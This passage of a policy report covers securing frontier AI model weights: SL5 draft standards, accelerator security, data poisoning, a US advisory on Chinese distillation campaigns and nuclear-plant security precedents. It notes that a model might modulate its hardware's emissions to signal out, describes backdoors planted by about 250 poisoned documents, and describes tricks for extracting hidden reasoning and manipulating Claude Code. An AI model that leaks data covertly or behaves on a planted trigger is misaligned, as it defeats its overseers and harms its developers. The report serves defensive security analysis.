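Bandwidth limits like this don't protect small secrets. Thiergart pointed out that algorithmic insights can be a couple of lines of code. At one megabit a second, even a ten-kilobyte file would leave in less than a tenth of a second. The cap also does little to prevent distillation. Someone who could read everything leaving the enclave would collect about 250 billion tokens of the model's output over the same 93 days, enough to be very useful in training a copy.

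The cap also doesn't stop anyone from carrying a disk out of the building. The draft requires companies to use encrypted disks for any transfer too large for the cap, so guards and the people who hold the keys have to protect those disks. Sabotage comes in through data and code entering the enclave, which a limit on outbound data doesn't affect.

### Sealed rooms

All the network's hardware, and every terminal connected to it, must be in what the draft calls a Red Zone. This is modeled on the SCIF, a room or building built and accredited to US intelligence standards (ICD 705) for handling highly classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles speech. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device, a camera or a microphone. Several of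 these rules would have prohibited the recorder at OpenAI.

Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is lying open, or within 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers. Staff can't lock away a running server, so a data centre would presumably have to meet the five-minute limit.

TEMPEST measures stop equipment from leaking information. Shielding in the walls blocks radio signals, and filters on the power supply prevent an eavesdropper from inferring what the machines are doing from the electricity they draw. The server racks inside the enclaves have their own shielding, which has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues also want the racks shielded because an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. They have not settled whether racks need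 the full 100 decibels.

Cables carrying enclave traffic out of a Red Zone run through hardened pipes with alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted. This is stricter than the usual SCIF rule, which covers only unencrypted traffic.

### Chips that shut out their own host

AI models run on accelerators, specialised chips installed in a host computer that feeds them data. An intruder who controls the host can often read the data the accelerator is processing. The draft therefore requires the accelerator to control access to its own memory. It receives encrypted data, blocks the host's access before decrypting them, and encrypts the results before restoring access. The accelerator must also encrypt what it sends to other accelerators, accept only software with a valid signature, and detect physical tampering.

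Each accelerator carries a secret key from the factory that it can use to prove its identity and what software it is running. This proof, called attestation, lets a company release weights only to approved chips. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such a scheme from the company OPAQUE, though the scheme's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

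Current chips fall short of the draft standard. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the host's processor, and commercial makers do not promise that these protections resist physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, including Intel's attestation keys. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a planted technician would have. Sealed rooms therefore help compensate for weak chips, and stronger chips would limit what someone inside the room could steal.

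Signatures also don't prevent a compromised host from copying the weights out by running approved, individually harmless operations in an unintended order. Researchers working on Huawei's Ascend chips have proposed that the accelerator check the order. A company could instead combine operations into larger programs and verify each program as a whole, which needs no help from the chipmaker but takes more engineering.

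Chipmakers have to add such features before a design goes to the factory, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to ask years earlier. Google can decide for itself because it designs its own accelerators, but companies that buy chips have to persuade their suppliers.

### Suppliers and their suppliers

Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection. The draft tells companies to list their suppliers, assess them continuously and write security requirements into contracts that also bind subcontractors. It also says they should look to the third tier of suppliers and beyond, and examine critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests.

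They also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, which is better at finding faults common to a whole batch than at finding a few altered chips. If a state had tampered with ten accelerators out of 10,000 and the company tested 100 at random, the sample would have just under a 10 per cent chance of including any of the ten, and testers might not recognise the tampering even if it did.

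### What a company can build alone

A company can set up the air gap, the enclaves, code signing and the outbound cap without government help. It can also buy the walls, interlocking doors, shielded racks and pairs of commercial encryptors itself. Chip security doesn't depend on the government either, but a company needs a willing manufacturer and several years.

According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), SL5 facilities could be built today to run finished models for uses such as national security. They would use proven technology, including data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Training is harder to isolate because it involves more people, more data and constantly changing code.

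Shielding and thick walls are much easier to include in a new building than to add to a finished one. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that operators are building AI data centres at an unprecedented rate, so companies are already making choices that will be expensive to reverse. The same applies to working habits. The forum post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* argues that engineers would lose much more productivity if a company waited until security was critical and then imposed a rushed solution.

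### Where a company can only imitate the state

Thiergart said in 2025 that SL5, unlike the levels below it, would require industry and government to work together. The draft shows what government would contribute, because it often has to specify a private substitute for something agencies already have.

| Need | The company's substitute | What government would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of secure buildings | Certification by the company's own security chief or site manager | Independent accreditation by officials who know of secret attack methods |
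| Control of emissions | Shielding and tests based on the public parts of the standards | The full standards, and testers who know what foreign services can pick up |
| Trustworthy suppliers | Audits, public records and inspections | Intelligence on hidden owners and links to foreign services |
| Trustworthy staff | The Task Force's SenL vetting levels | Clearance investigations, or access to some of the same records |
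| Strong encryptors | Commercial products validated to a federal standard | NSA-certified "Type 1" products, available only to agencies and their contractors |
| Trustworthy chip factories | Lists of approved manufacturers | Access to the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme for some components |

Self-certification is the weakest substitute and the one the government could most easily replace. A security chief who refuses to approve a building may delay a project worth billions of dollars to the employer. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether private accreditation gives meaningful assurance. An outside auditor would remove most of the conflict of interest but still wouldn't know which attacks had secretly defeated similar buildings.

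For emissions testing, the draft relies on a 1992 NSA standard that the public can read only in part, and the draft's references link to copies on private websites. A company that doesn't know how faint a signal a foreign service can read can partly compensate by buying more shielding than it probably needs, but that may still leave a gap at a frequency or in a component it didn't think to test.

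Extra spending can't make up for missing intelligence about suppliers. An audit can establish who owns a supplier on paper and whether its factory follows the rules, but it won't reveal that a foreign service has recruited one of the engineers. An intelligence agency may know this from an intercepted message, but it has to be willing to tell the AI company, and a warning could expose the source.

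The government has begun to publish guidance for AI data centres. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, SP 800-239, that analyses threats and proposes basic protections. Public guidance can't include the secret knowledge in the table's last column. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a larger national effort to reach SL5.

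### What no one can yet do

A state can sabotage a model by placing harmful material where the company will collect it as training data. The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until software has screened it. People then review what the software flags. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that a real solution needs a research breakthrough.

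An attacker may need to poison very little training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If an attacker planted 25,000 such documents and a filter caught 99 per cent of them, 250 would get through, and the human reviewers would not see them because the software would not have flagged them. That backdoor only made models produce gibberish, and nobody has shown that so few documents could cause subtler sabotage in a much larger model. Still, a company that relies on filtering alone is taking a considerable risk.

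The other unsolved problem is protecting the connection between distant sites. The Task Force doesn't know whether even several good encryptors in a row can protect a long cable from the strongest states. A state can record the traffic for years and wait for a flaw to appear. If encryptors aren't enough, companies would have to move large amounts of data between sites on disks, and staff in distant offices might lose their connection to the SL5 Network.

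### The cost to research

Training across several sites would be affected most. Companies divide large training runs between data centres partly because no single site has enough power. At each step of training, every site calculates adjustments to the model's weights and shares them with the others. These updates are about as large as the model itself, so a connection fast enough to share them is also fast enough to leak the weights.

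If each update to the trillion-parameter model takes two bytes per parameter and the sites share one every ten seconds, each site has to send 1.6 terabits a second. A connection running at that rate could carry the weights out in five seconds. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, shares updates about 500 times less often, but the lower average rate could still carry the weights out in about 42 minutes.

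Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that staff could carry updates between sites on disks once a day. If each training step took ten seconds, each site would complete 8,640 steps between updates, and the sites' versions of the model could diverge. The suggestion is meant for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. This method suits separate sites better because much of the computing goes into the practice. For other kinds of training, a company might have to fit the whole run into one very large building.

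The rules for Red Zones could be almost as disruptive. Only people with SenL-5 approval, the Task Force's highest vetting level, may be in one without an escort, and at least two authorised people must always be present. The Task Force designed SenL-5 for the few custodians of the weights. But every terminal on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, so a researcher who never works with the weights would need either the same approval or an escort all day. Unless a later version relaxes the rule for the outer network, a company would have to put much of its research staff through its most intrusive checks.

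Thiergart herself warned in 2025 against copying government practice unchanged. She worried that clearances would be slow, that companies would lose foreign engineers, that strict compartments would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. The draft addresses the last problem by allowing secure offices in cities, but these depend on long-distance links that the Task Force isn't sure it can protect.

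Nobody has yet published a measurement of how much slower research would be behind an air gap. The SL5 Task Force is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies and plans to test researchers' productivity there, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. AI models could reduce the slowdown, since a capable model inside the network can answer many questions that people would otherwise look up online.

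Detailed public criticism of the draft is scarce. In a January 2026 discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, before the draft appeared, a commenter argued that trying to secure model weights was futile because attackers could always exploit a model by using it. Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, replied as luiscosio that the group was testing very narrow channels for questions and answers, and that these were not meant to be practical for today's models. The commenter's argument is strong for a model that anyone can use over the internet, but weaker for one that only a company's own researchers can access.

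A company that sells access to its best model can't keep that model entirely inside the SL5 Network, which has no public connections. It could sell a less capable model and keep the best one for research, as the draft assumes companies will want to do. Until automated research earns more than sales to customers, the company would lose revenue by doing this, and some of its customers would move to a competitor that still sold its best model.

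## What government agencies do for the companies today

American agencies already help AI companies against foreign rivals, mostly with warnings, written guidance and tests of new models. Their most detailed public warning is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. In it, on 8 September 2026, the agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies, the companies did this without a break-in, by putting questions to the models and training their own models on the answers.

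### Copying a model by asking it questions

The six companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have made millions of requests to versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and collected billions of tokens. This technique, distillation, is also an ordinary way for developers to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, as Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. The agencies object to its use on a huge scale, in disguise and against the American companies' terms of use.

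A campaign first has to get around American companies' restrictions on sales to China. The Chinese companies used "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that pass requests along and hide their origin. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Central software spread the requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and removed identifying details. If a provider blocked one route, the software switched to another.

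The most valuable output is a model's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering. A model trained on those steps learns a method as well as answers, so American companies hide much of the reasoning from customers. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the distillers got around this by asking a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected its requests to that model within 24 hours, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

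Defences built around the weights do nothing to stop distillation, because a distiller needs only the model's answers. A company can't air-gap answers it sells over the internet or require two people to approve each one, and it can't cap its outgoing data below what its paying customers use.

Distillation yields less than theft would. It cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Khaleej Times. But distillation does not transfer the original model's safeguards, as Meserole (2026), head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape*. If the copier then publishes its model's weights, anyone can use the copied abilities without the original developer's restrictions.

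### What no single company could see

Suppose a distiller wants 10 million answers in 100 days. A single account would have to send 100,000 requests a day, which no provider would miss. With 20,000 accounts, each would send five a day, about what an ordinary customer might send. If the distiller also divides the accounts evenly among four providers, each provider sees only a quarter of the campaign.

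A government agency can combine what the providers know. It may also have information that isn't in any provider's logs, such as what a Chinese company did with the answers. The agencies named the Chinese models that the data went into but did not explain how they knew. They may have had secret intelligence, or they may have compared the finished models with the American ones, which a private laboratory could also do.

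Some of the information had come from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and Anthropic had accused Alibaba. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" in a memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The agencies added to this by presenting the campaigns together and giving the accusations official backing.

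The companies also do some of this work privately. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. But xAI, whose Grok models were among the targets, was not on the list of members that Meserole gave Congress in June 2026.

### How good the evidence is

The agencies published no account records or traffic samples. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, from Chinese state media, complains that they provided no evidence. Some of the agencies' dates also conflict with the models' release dates. They list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. Three of these, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released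 the first versions of V3 and R1 by January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may have meant the later versions DeepSeek released during 2025, but they don't say so.

The timing also weakens their claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek published that figure for V3 in December 2024 and said at the time that it excluded earlier research. Answers from older models such as GPT-4o could have made V3 cheaper to develop, but models released in 2025 came too late to contribute.

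The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that permits this kind of use. Such errors suggest that the agencies collected every sign of American models' output in Chinese training data without always separating permitted uses from forbidden ones.

The general accusation is better supported than these details. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distilling American models had become mainstream industrial practice. It also found that Beijing was encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The review did not depend on the agencies' secret sources. But Beijing's encouragement of distillation doesn't prove that officials approved of fake accounts.

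The agencies claim only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is much weaker than saying Beijing ordered them. The attackers therefore don't fit neatly into RAND's grades. They have the staff and budgets of companies and may never use an intelligence service's tools, but like state hackers, they have little reason to fear arrest at home.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique and says that American companies have distilled many Chinese models themselves. The ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary commerce, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026),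 and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions.

The charge of a double standard is partly fair. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that American AI companies face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission. But learning from a model that its maker has published for anyone to use is different from evading a ban with false accounts. China's comparison is therefore a better response to the complaint about distillation in general than to the complaint about how the Chinese companies got access.

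### Advice without orders

The agencies asked American companies to detect the campaigns, make the stolen answers less useful, and share what they learn with one another and with cloud providers and resellers.

Most of the signs to look for are patterns unusual for a human user. An account may run day and night without a pause, or reach its maximum usage as soon as someone opens it. Groups of accounts may also change their behaviour together. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that the agencies want companies to check customers' identities more strictly.

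A company can make its answers less useful for distillation by showing less reasoning, varying the style, or reaching a correct answer by a different path each time. It can also secretly move a suspected distiller to a weaker model. Distillers test the quality of the answers they receive and would switch accounts if they knew about the move. The agencies want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, so that the changes don't spoil legitimate tests.

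Degrading answers for suspected distillers may also harm honest customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to distillers, and its software flags 90 per cent of the distillers and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would catch 18,000 distillers and flag nearly 100,000 honest customers, so about 85 per cent of those getting worse answers would be honest customers. A company could limit the harm by degrading answers only after a second check, but the distiller would keep collecting good answers until the check was finished.

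The agencies left the work and the expense to the companies. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, only "strongly urge[d]" them to act, MeriTalk reported. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not name anyone to organize the sharing they recommended, or say what legal protection the participants would need. Anthropic added new safeguards in October. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that one of them stops users from editing a conversation's history, which is a way to extract the model's reasoning.

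Companies can close distillers' accounts, but only a government can impose sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* proposes putting the distillers on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to the foreign companies on it, but the government had not done this by mid-October. American officials also raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, but the regulators made no concrete commitments.

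In November the Commerce Department instead restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chip controls may therefore slow a distiller more than blocking its accounts would, since it needs computing power to train on the model outputs it has collected.

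### What operates and what is only announced

The distillation advisory is one of several forms of government help, and almost none of them obliges a company to protect its weights better.

| Arrangement | State of play | Duty to protect weights better |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's AI Security Center | Operating since 2023 | None; it gives advice |
| Commerce Department testing agreements | Operating; more than 40 assessments by May 2026 | None; they examine models |
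| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | A plan for agencies to carry out | None |
| Defence act, December 2025 | Law; takes effect through Pentagon contracts | For contractors, once it is in their contracts |
| Intelligence act, December 2025 | Law; directs the NSA to write guidance | None on companies |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary scheme; no public confirmation of its use by late summer | None |
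| National security directive, June 2026 | Instructions to agencies | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies have signed | A promise that no court can enforce |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Has a head | None announced |

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023 as a unit within the part of the NSA that works with private companies. In April 2024, the center and allied agencies published advice on running AI systems securely, including isolating the storage of model weights and protecting it with hardware. The center can draw on secret knowledge of foreign hackers for such advice, but companies are free to ignore it.

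The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release. By May 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards so that it can look for dangerous abilities. Working with Anthropic, CAISI found ways around a model's restrictions, which Anthropic then fixed. These tests can help a company judge how much harm a stolen model could do, but not how easily someone could steal it. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent legal standing. White House officials pushed out one of its directors after four days over his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

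The White House addressed theft more directly in its AI Action Plan, which asked defence, homeland security, commerce and intelligence agencies to help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. The plan also called for technical standards for high-security data centres and a new centre for sharing information about threats to AI. Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be quicker than building new institutions.

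In the annual defence act of December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering theft of weights, insider threats and tampering. Companies that want a contract will have to meet the framework's requirements, but because the duty comes from the contract, it need not cover an unreleased research model that the Pentagon isn't buying. The intelligence act that passed with the defence act directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states.

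The executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. R&D World (2026) reports that models qualify based on a classified test of their hacking ability. The order rules out compulsory licensing. The directive from the same month requires defence and intelligence agencies to obtain the best models quickly and avoid depending on one supplier.

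According to ExecutiveGov, NSA deputy director Timothy Kosiba has said that the agency wants "access to all the models", but he did not say whether any developer had yet given it an unreleased one. If the NSA runs a model on its own machines, it can test the model against classified networks, but this creates another copy of the weights to protect.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what Donald Trump calls super intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor who checked security and published the results could give companies a strong reason to improve, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can sue a company for breaking it. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super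 Intelligence Force. The appointment gives Clayton no new authority over private companies. His existing post matters more, because it lets him press the intelligence agencies to share what they know.

One federal rule covered model weights directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and repealed it in November 2026, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. The requirement would have influenced where companies stored their models, but thieves would have ignored it.

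Binding security duties on AI companies come from California and the European Union. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that covers how they secure unreleased model weights. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models sold there, including American ones. Neither law specifies a RAND security level. The California law lets each company write its own plan, so a company can comply by publishing and following a modest one.

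### Why secret warnings stay secret

The most useful information an agency could give a company is often classified. Recipients must have a clearance and a need to know, and they usually have to read the material in an approved room. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors clearances for some people in private industry. Even so, if a company's security chief learns from a classified briefing that a foreign intelligence service has compromised a piece of software, the engineers who would have to replace it may not be cleared to hear why.

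Agencies also protect their sources. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign officer mentions a recruit at an AI company. If the company suddenly dismisses that person, the officer will wonder how it found out and may stop using the channel, in which case the NSA would lose all later messages on it, including any about other companies. To avoid this, an agency can wait for other evidence or issue an unclassified version without the revealing details. Removing those details makes the warning easier to share but also gives readers less reason to believe it, as the dispute over the distillation advisory shows.

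When American intelligence agencies learn that someone intends to kill, kidnap or seriously injure a person, they have a formal duty to warn that person. That duty does not cover the theft of a company's secrets, but a 2013 executive order tells the government to produce unclassified reports for specific targets of cyberattacks while protecting its sources. So in practice, officials decide case by case whether a warning is worth the risk to the source.

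Sharing between companies raises legal questions even when nothing is classified. Competitors who exchange information about customers and prices can break antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing about cyber threats was unlikely to break it. But information about a dangerous new model could also reveal a company's plans. Export-control law can apply if a technical detail reaches a foreign colleague. Meserole asked for clear guidance on antitrust and export controls, and on when the public could obtain what a company had voluntarily told an agency.

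The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to remove much of this worry. It protects companies from lawsuits over threat information they share under its rules, gives them an antitrust exemption, and exempts what they share with the government from public-records requests. Congress let the Act lapse in October 2025, revived it in November, and in early 2026 extended it only to 30 September. A company needs to check whether Congress has renewed it again before relying on it.

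Even while in force, the act is poorly suited to sharing information about distillation. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, and a developer who pools premium subscriptions may have done nothing more than that. False identities and proxies that defeat a provider's geographic blocks are more likely to qualify, since the act covers methods of defeating security controls. A company's lawyers could therefore approve sharing the address of a transfer station but hesitate to share a list of suspicious subscribers.

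In Britain, the people who advise companies are closer to those with access to secret intelligence. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and publishes advice for industry, including guidelines for secure AI development issued with CISA in 2023. The AI Security Institute, in the government's technology department, tests what models can do. Meserole cites its April 2026 finding that GPT-5.5 could solve a complex simulated cyberattack. Like CAISI, the institute mainly examines models rather than companies' defences. The government's 2025 code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI is voluntary, and neither the centre nor the institute can order Google DeepMind, which is based in London, to protect its weights better.

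### A dangerous finding in December

Companies also warn agencies. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director disclosed that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the companies had first raised the matter privately.

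The agencies consulted the companies and concluded that the discoveries were not an immediate and widespread threat. The NSA still urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which should withstand future quantum computers. According to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, it told operators to find and remove several weaker methods. It also told them to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix at once. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI publicly supported the change.

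The companies supplied the discoveries, and the NSA supplied its authority to set encryption rules for the government's most sensitive networks. By warning the agencies privately, the companies gave them time to prepare instructions before foreign governments learned that anything was wrong. In 1974, by contrast, IBM discovered a code-breaking method that the NSA already knew and was keeping secret.

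The government has not said what the discoveries are, so a bank or hospital can follow the general advice to upgrade but can't tell which of its systems to replace first. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that Anthropic published four papers on 30 November about the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, but that nobody has confirmed whether these are the findings behind the warning. If the agencies published the details, they would help attackers as well as banks and hospitals.

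The companies also have to keep any unpublished findings safe during the upgrade. The upgrade could take years, because some devices check their own software with encryption built into the hardware and may have to be replaced. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A new method of breaking a cipher is an algorithmic insight, so a cap on outgoing data would not protect it. Philip Reiner, a co-founder of the SL5 Task Force, told CBS News that AI companies must secure their models "like the national security assets they've become". The government has advised them on how to do that, but no federal law requires it.

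## How nuclear plants and defence contractors share security with the state

Federal law imposes security duties on some private firms that hold material or information that hostile states want. Nuclear power companies must be ready to fight off an armed attack, up to a limit the government sets. Defence contractors must submit to government inspection before they may hold classified information. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, compares leading AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and calls for government audits of their data centres and federal vetting of their staff for the riskiest models.

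### The attacker a nuclear plant must defeat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines the kind of attacker their operators must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. The current definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and know which equipment to destroy. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, may arrive in several groups by land or water, and may have help from an employee. They may also use a truck bomb, a boat bomb or a cyberattack.

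The public definition omits the number of attackers, the exact weapons and the size of the bombs. Those details are in separate guidance, which only people with clearance and a need to know may read. According to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the Commission chose the number of attackers after studying hundreds of terrorist attacks and consulting police and intelligence agencies. The Commission can update the guidance without rewriting the rule, as long as the changes stay within the rule's terms.

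This lets the government use secret intelligence without disclosing the details. A plant's security chief needs to know how many attackers the guards must stop, but not which intercepted message led the government to raise the number. Agencies that hesitate to warn an AI company about a particular spy could more safely tell every AI company to plan for a certain number of planted employees.

The threat defined by the Commission includes only attacks "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". Guards can generally carry only weapons that civilians may own, so the threat excludes attacks that only military weapons could stop, mainly attacks from the air. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the 2007 rule asked the Commission to consider barriers against aircraft, such as a ring of steel beams. The Commission declined, relying on airport security, military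 air defences and its own orders requiring operators to prepare to limit the damage from a crash.

### Enemies of the United States

An older rule, NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), goes further. It does not require operators to take measures specifically against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule dates from a dispute over two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, argued that the government should consider a bombing attack from Cuba before it let a power company build them.

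The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, replied that nobody could practicably design a reactor to withstand every modern weapon, and that the armed forces already protected the country from foreign attack. The danger to a reactor was therefore "a risk that is shared by the nation as a whole". Judge McGowan (1968) upheld the rule in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*. Regulators copied the exemption into *Attacks and destructive acts*, a section of the newer rules for advanced reactors in the Code of Federal Regulations.

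The exemption is narrow. In 1994, after the bombing of the World Trade Center, the NRC told operators to install barriers against truck bombs. The industry argued that the exemption protected it from this expense. The Commission answered that truck barriers are practical to build, unlike missile defences. In 2007 it added that the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, regardless of who they are or who sent them. Guards must therefore be able to stop a raid of the specified strength even if a foreign government is behind it.

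Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, challenged the 2007 rule in court with a Californian group and the state of New York. It argued that the abilities of private guards should not determine the threat that plants must defend against. The court's majority rejected the challenge in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Hall, 2009), finding that the Commission had only spelled out a standard it had long applied. The judges were deciding whether the Commission had acted arbitrarily, so the ruling does not show that the division of work is good.

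Some members of the public argued that because private guards can't stop an air attack, the government should take over security at the plants. The Commission replied that it had no power to do so. It also thought that soldiers or federal guards would create a second chain of command at a plant, which could make the reactor harder to keep safe during an attack.

The critics are right that the limit of a guard's ability is not a measure of the danger beyond it. The arrangement makes sense only if someone else deals with that danger. For aircraft, the Commission could at least name the agencies responsible, and it held an exercise with several of them in 2006. It refused to define a precise boundary between the operator's duties and the state's because it wanted both to respond to as many kinds of attack as possible.

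### Mock attacks

The NRC tests guards with force-on-force exercises. Inspectors first look for weak points in a plant's defences, with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides use simulated weapons, and a separate shift of guards protects the plant from real attackers.

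Early on, these exercises exposed serious weaknesses. Lyman (2026) reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the attackers, even after their owners had strengthened security for the tests. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety. By his account, the embarrassed industry persuaded the NRC to end the programme that summer. Staff objections and press coverage forced the NRC to restore it, and in 2005 Congress made regular exercises a legal requirement.

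In 2025 the guards succeeded in 30 of 33 exercises, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. They failed in two, and in one the attackers simulated destroying some of their targets before the guards stopped them. The failure rate of 6 per cent, compared with 47 per cent in 1998, suggests progress, though the older figure counts plants instead of single exercises, and teams managed by the industry now play the attackers. NRC staff wrote in 2026 that, after years of tests, the exercises still revealed weaknesses that inspectors could not readily find in a plant's security plans, although staff had found fewer of them over time.

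The NRC's commissioners have nevertheless decided to stop running the exercises after the inspection cycle ending in 2028. Inspectors will instead watch one exercise that the operator runs (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The industry's lobbying group had asked for this change. For the transition, the NRC says that using operators' resources to develop the scenarios saves effort and that it will keep the power to approve them. Lyman calls the later handover to operators legally dubious and fears that companies will arrange tests they can pass. The pre-2001 results support his concern, because the government supplied the attackers and chose the scenarios for those exercises.

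Plants fall short of security rules most often on computer security, which accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. Nearly all 61 were of very low significance. The NRC began regular computer security inspections only in 2022 and expects the number of findings to fall as the plants' programmes mature.

### Permission to hold secrets

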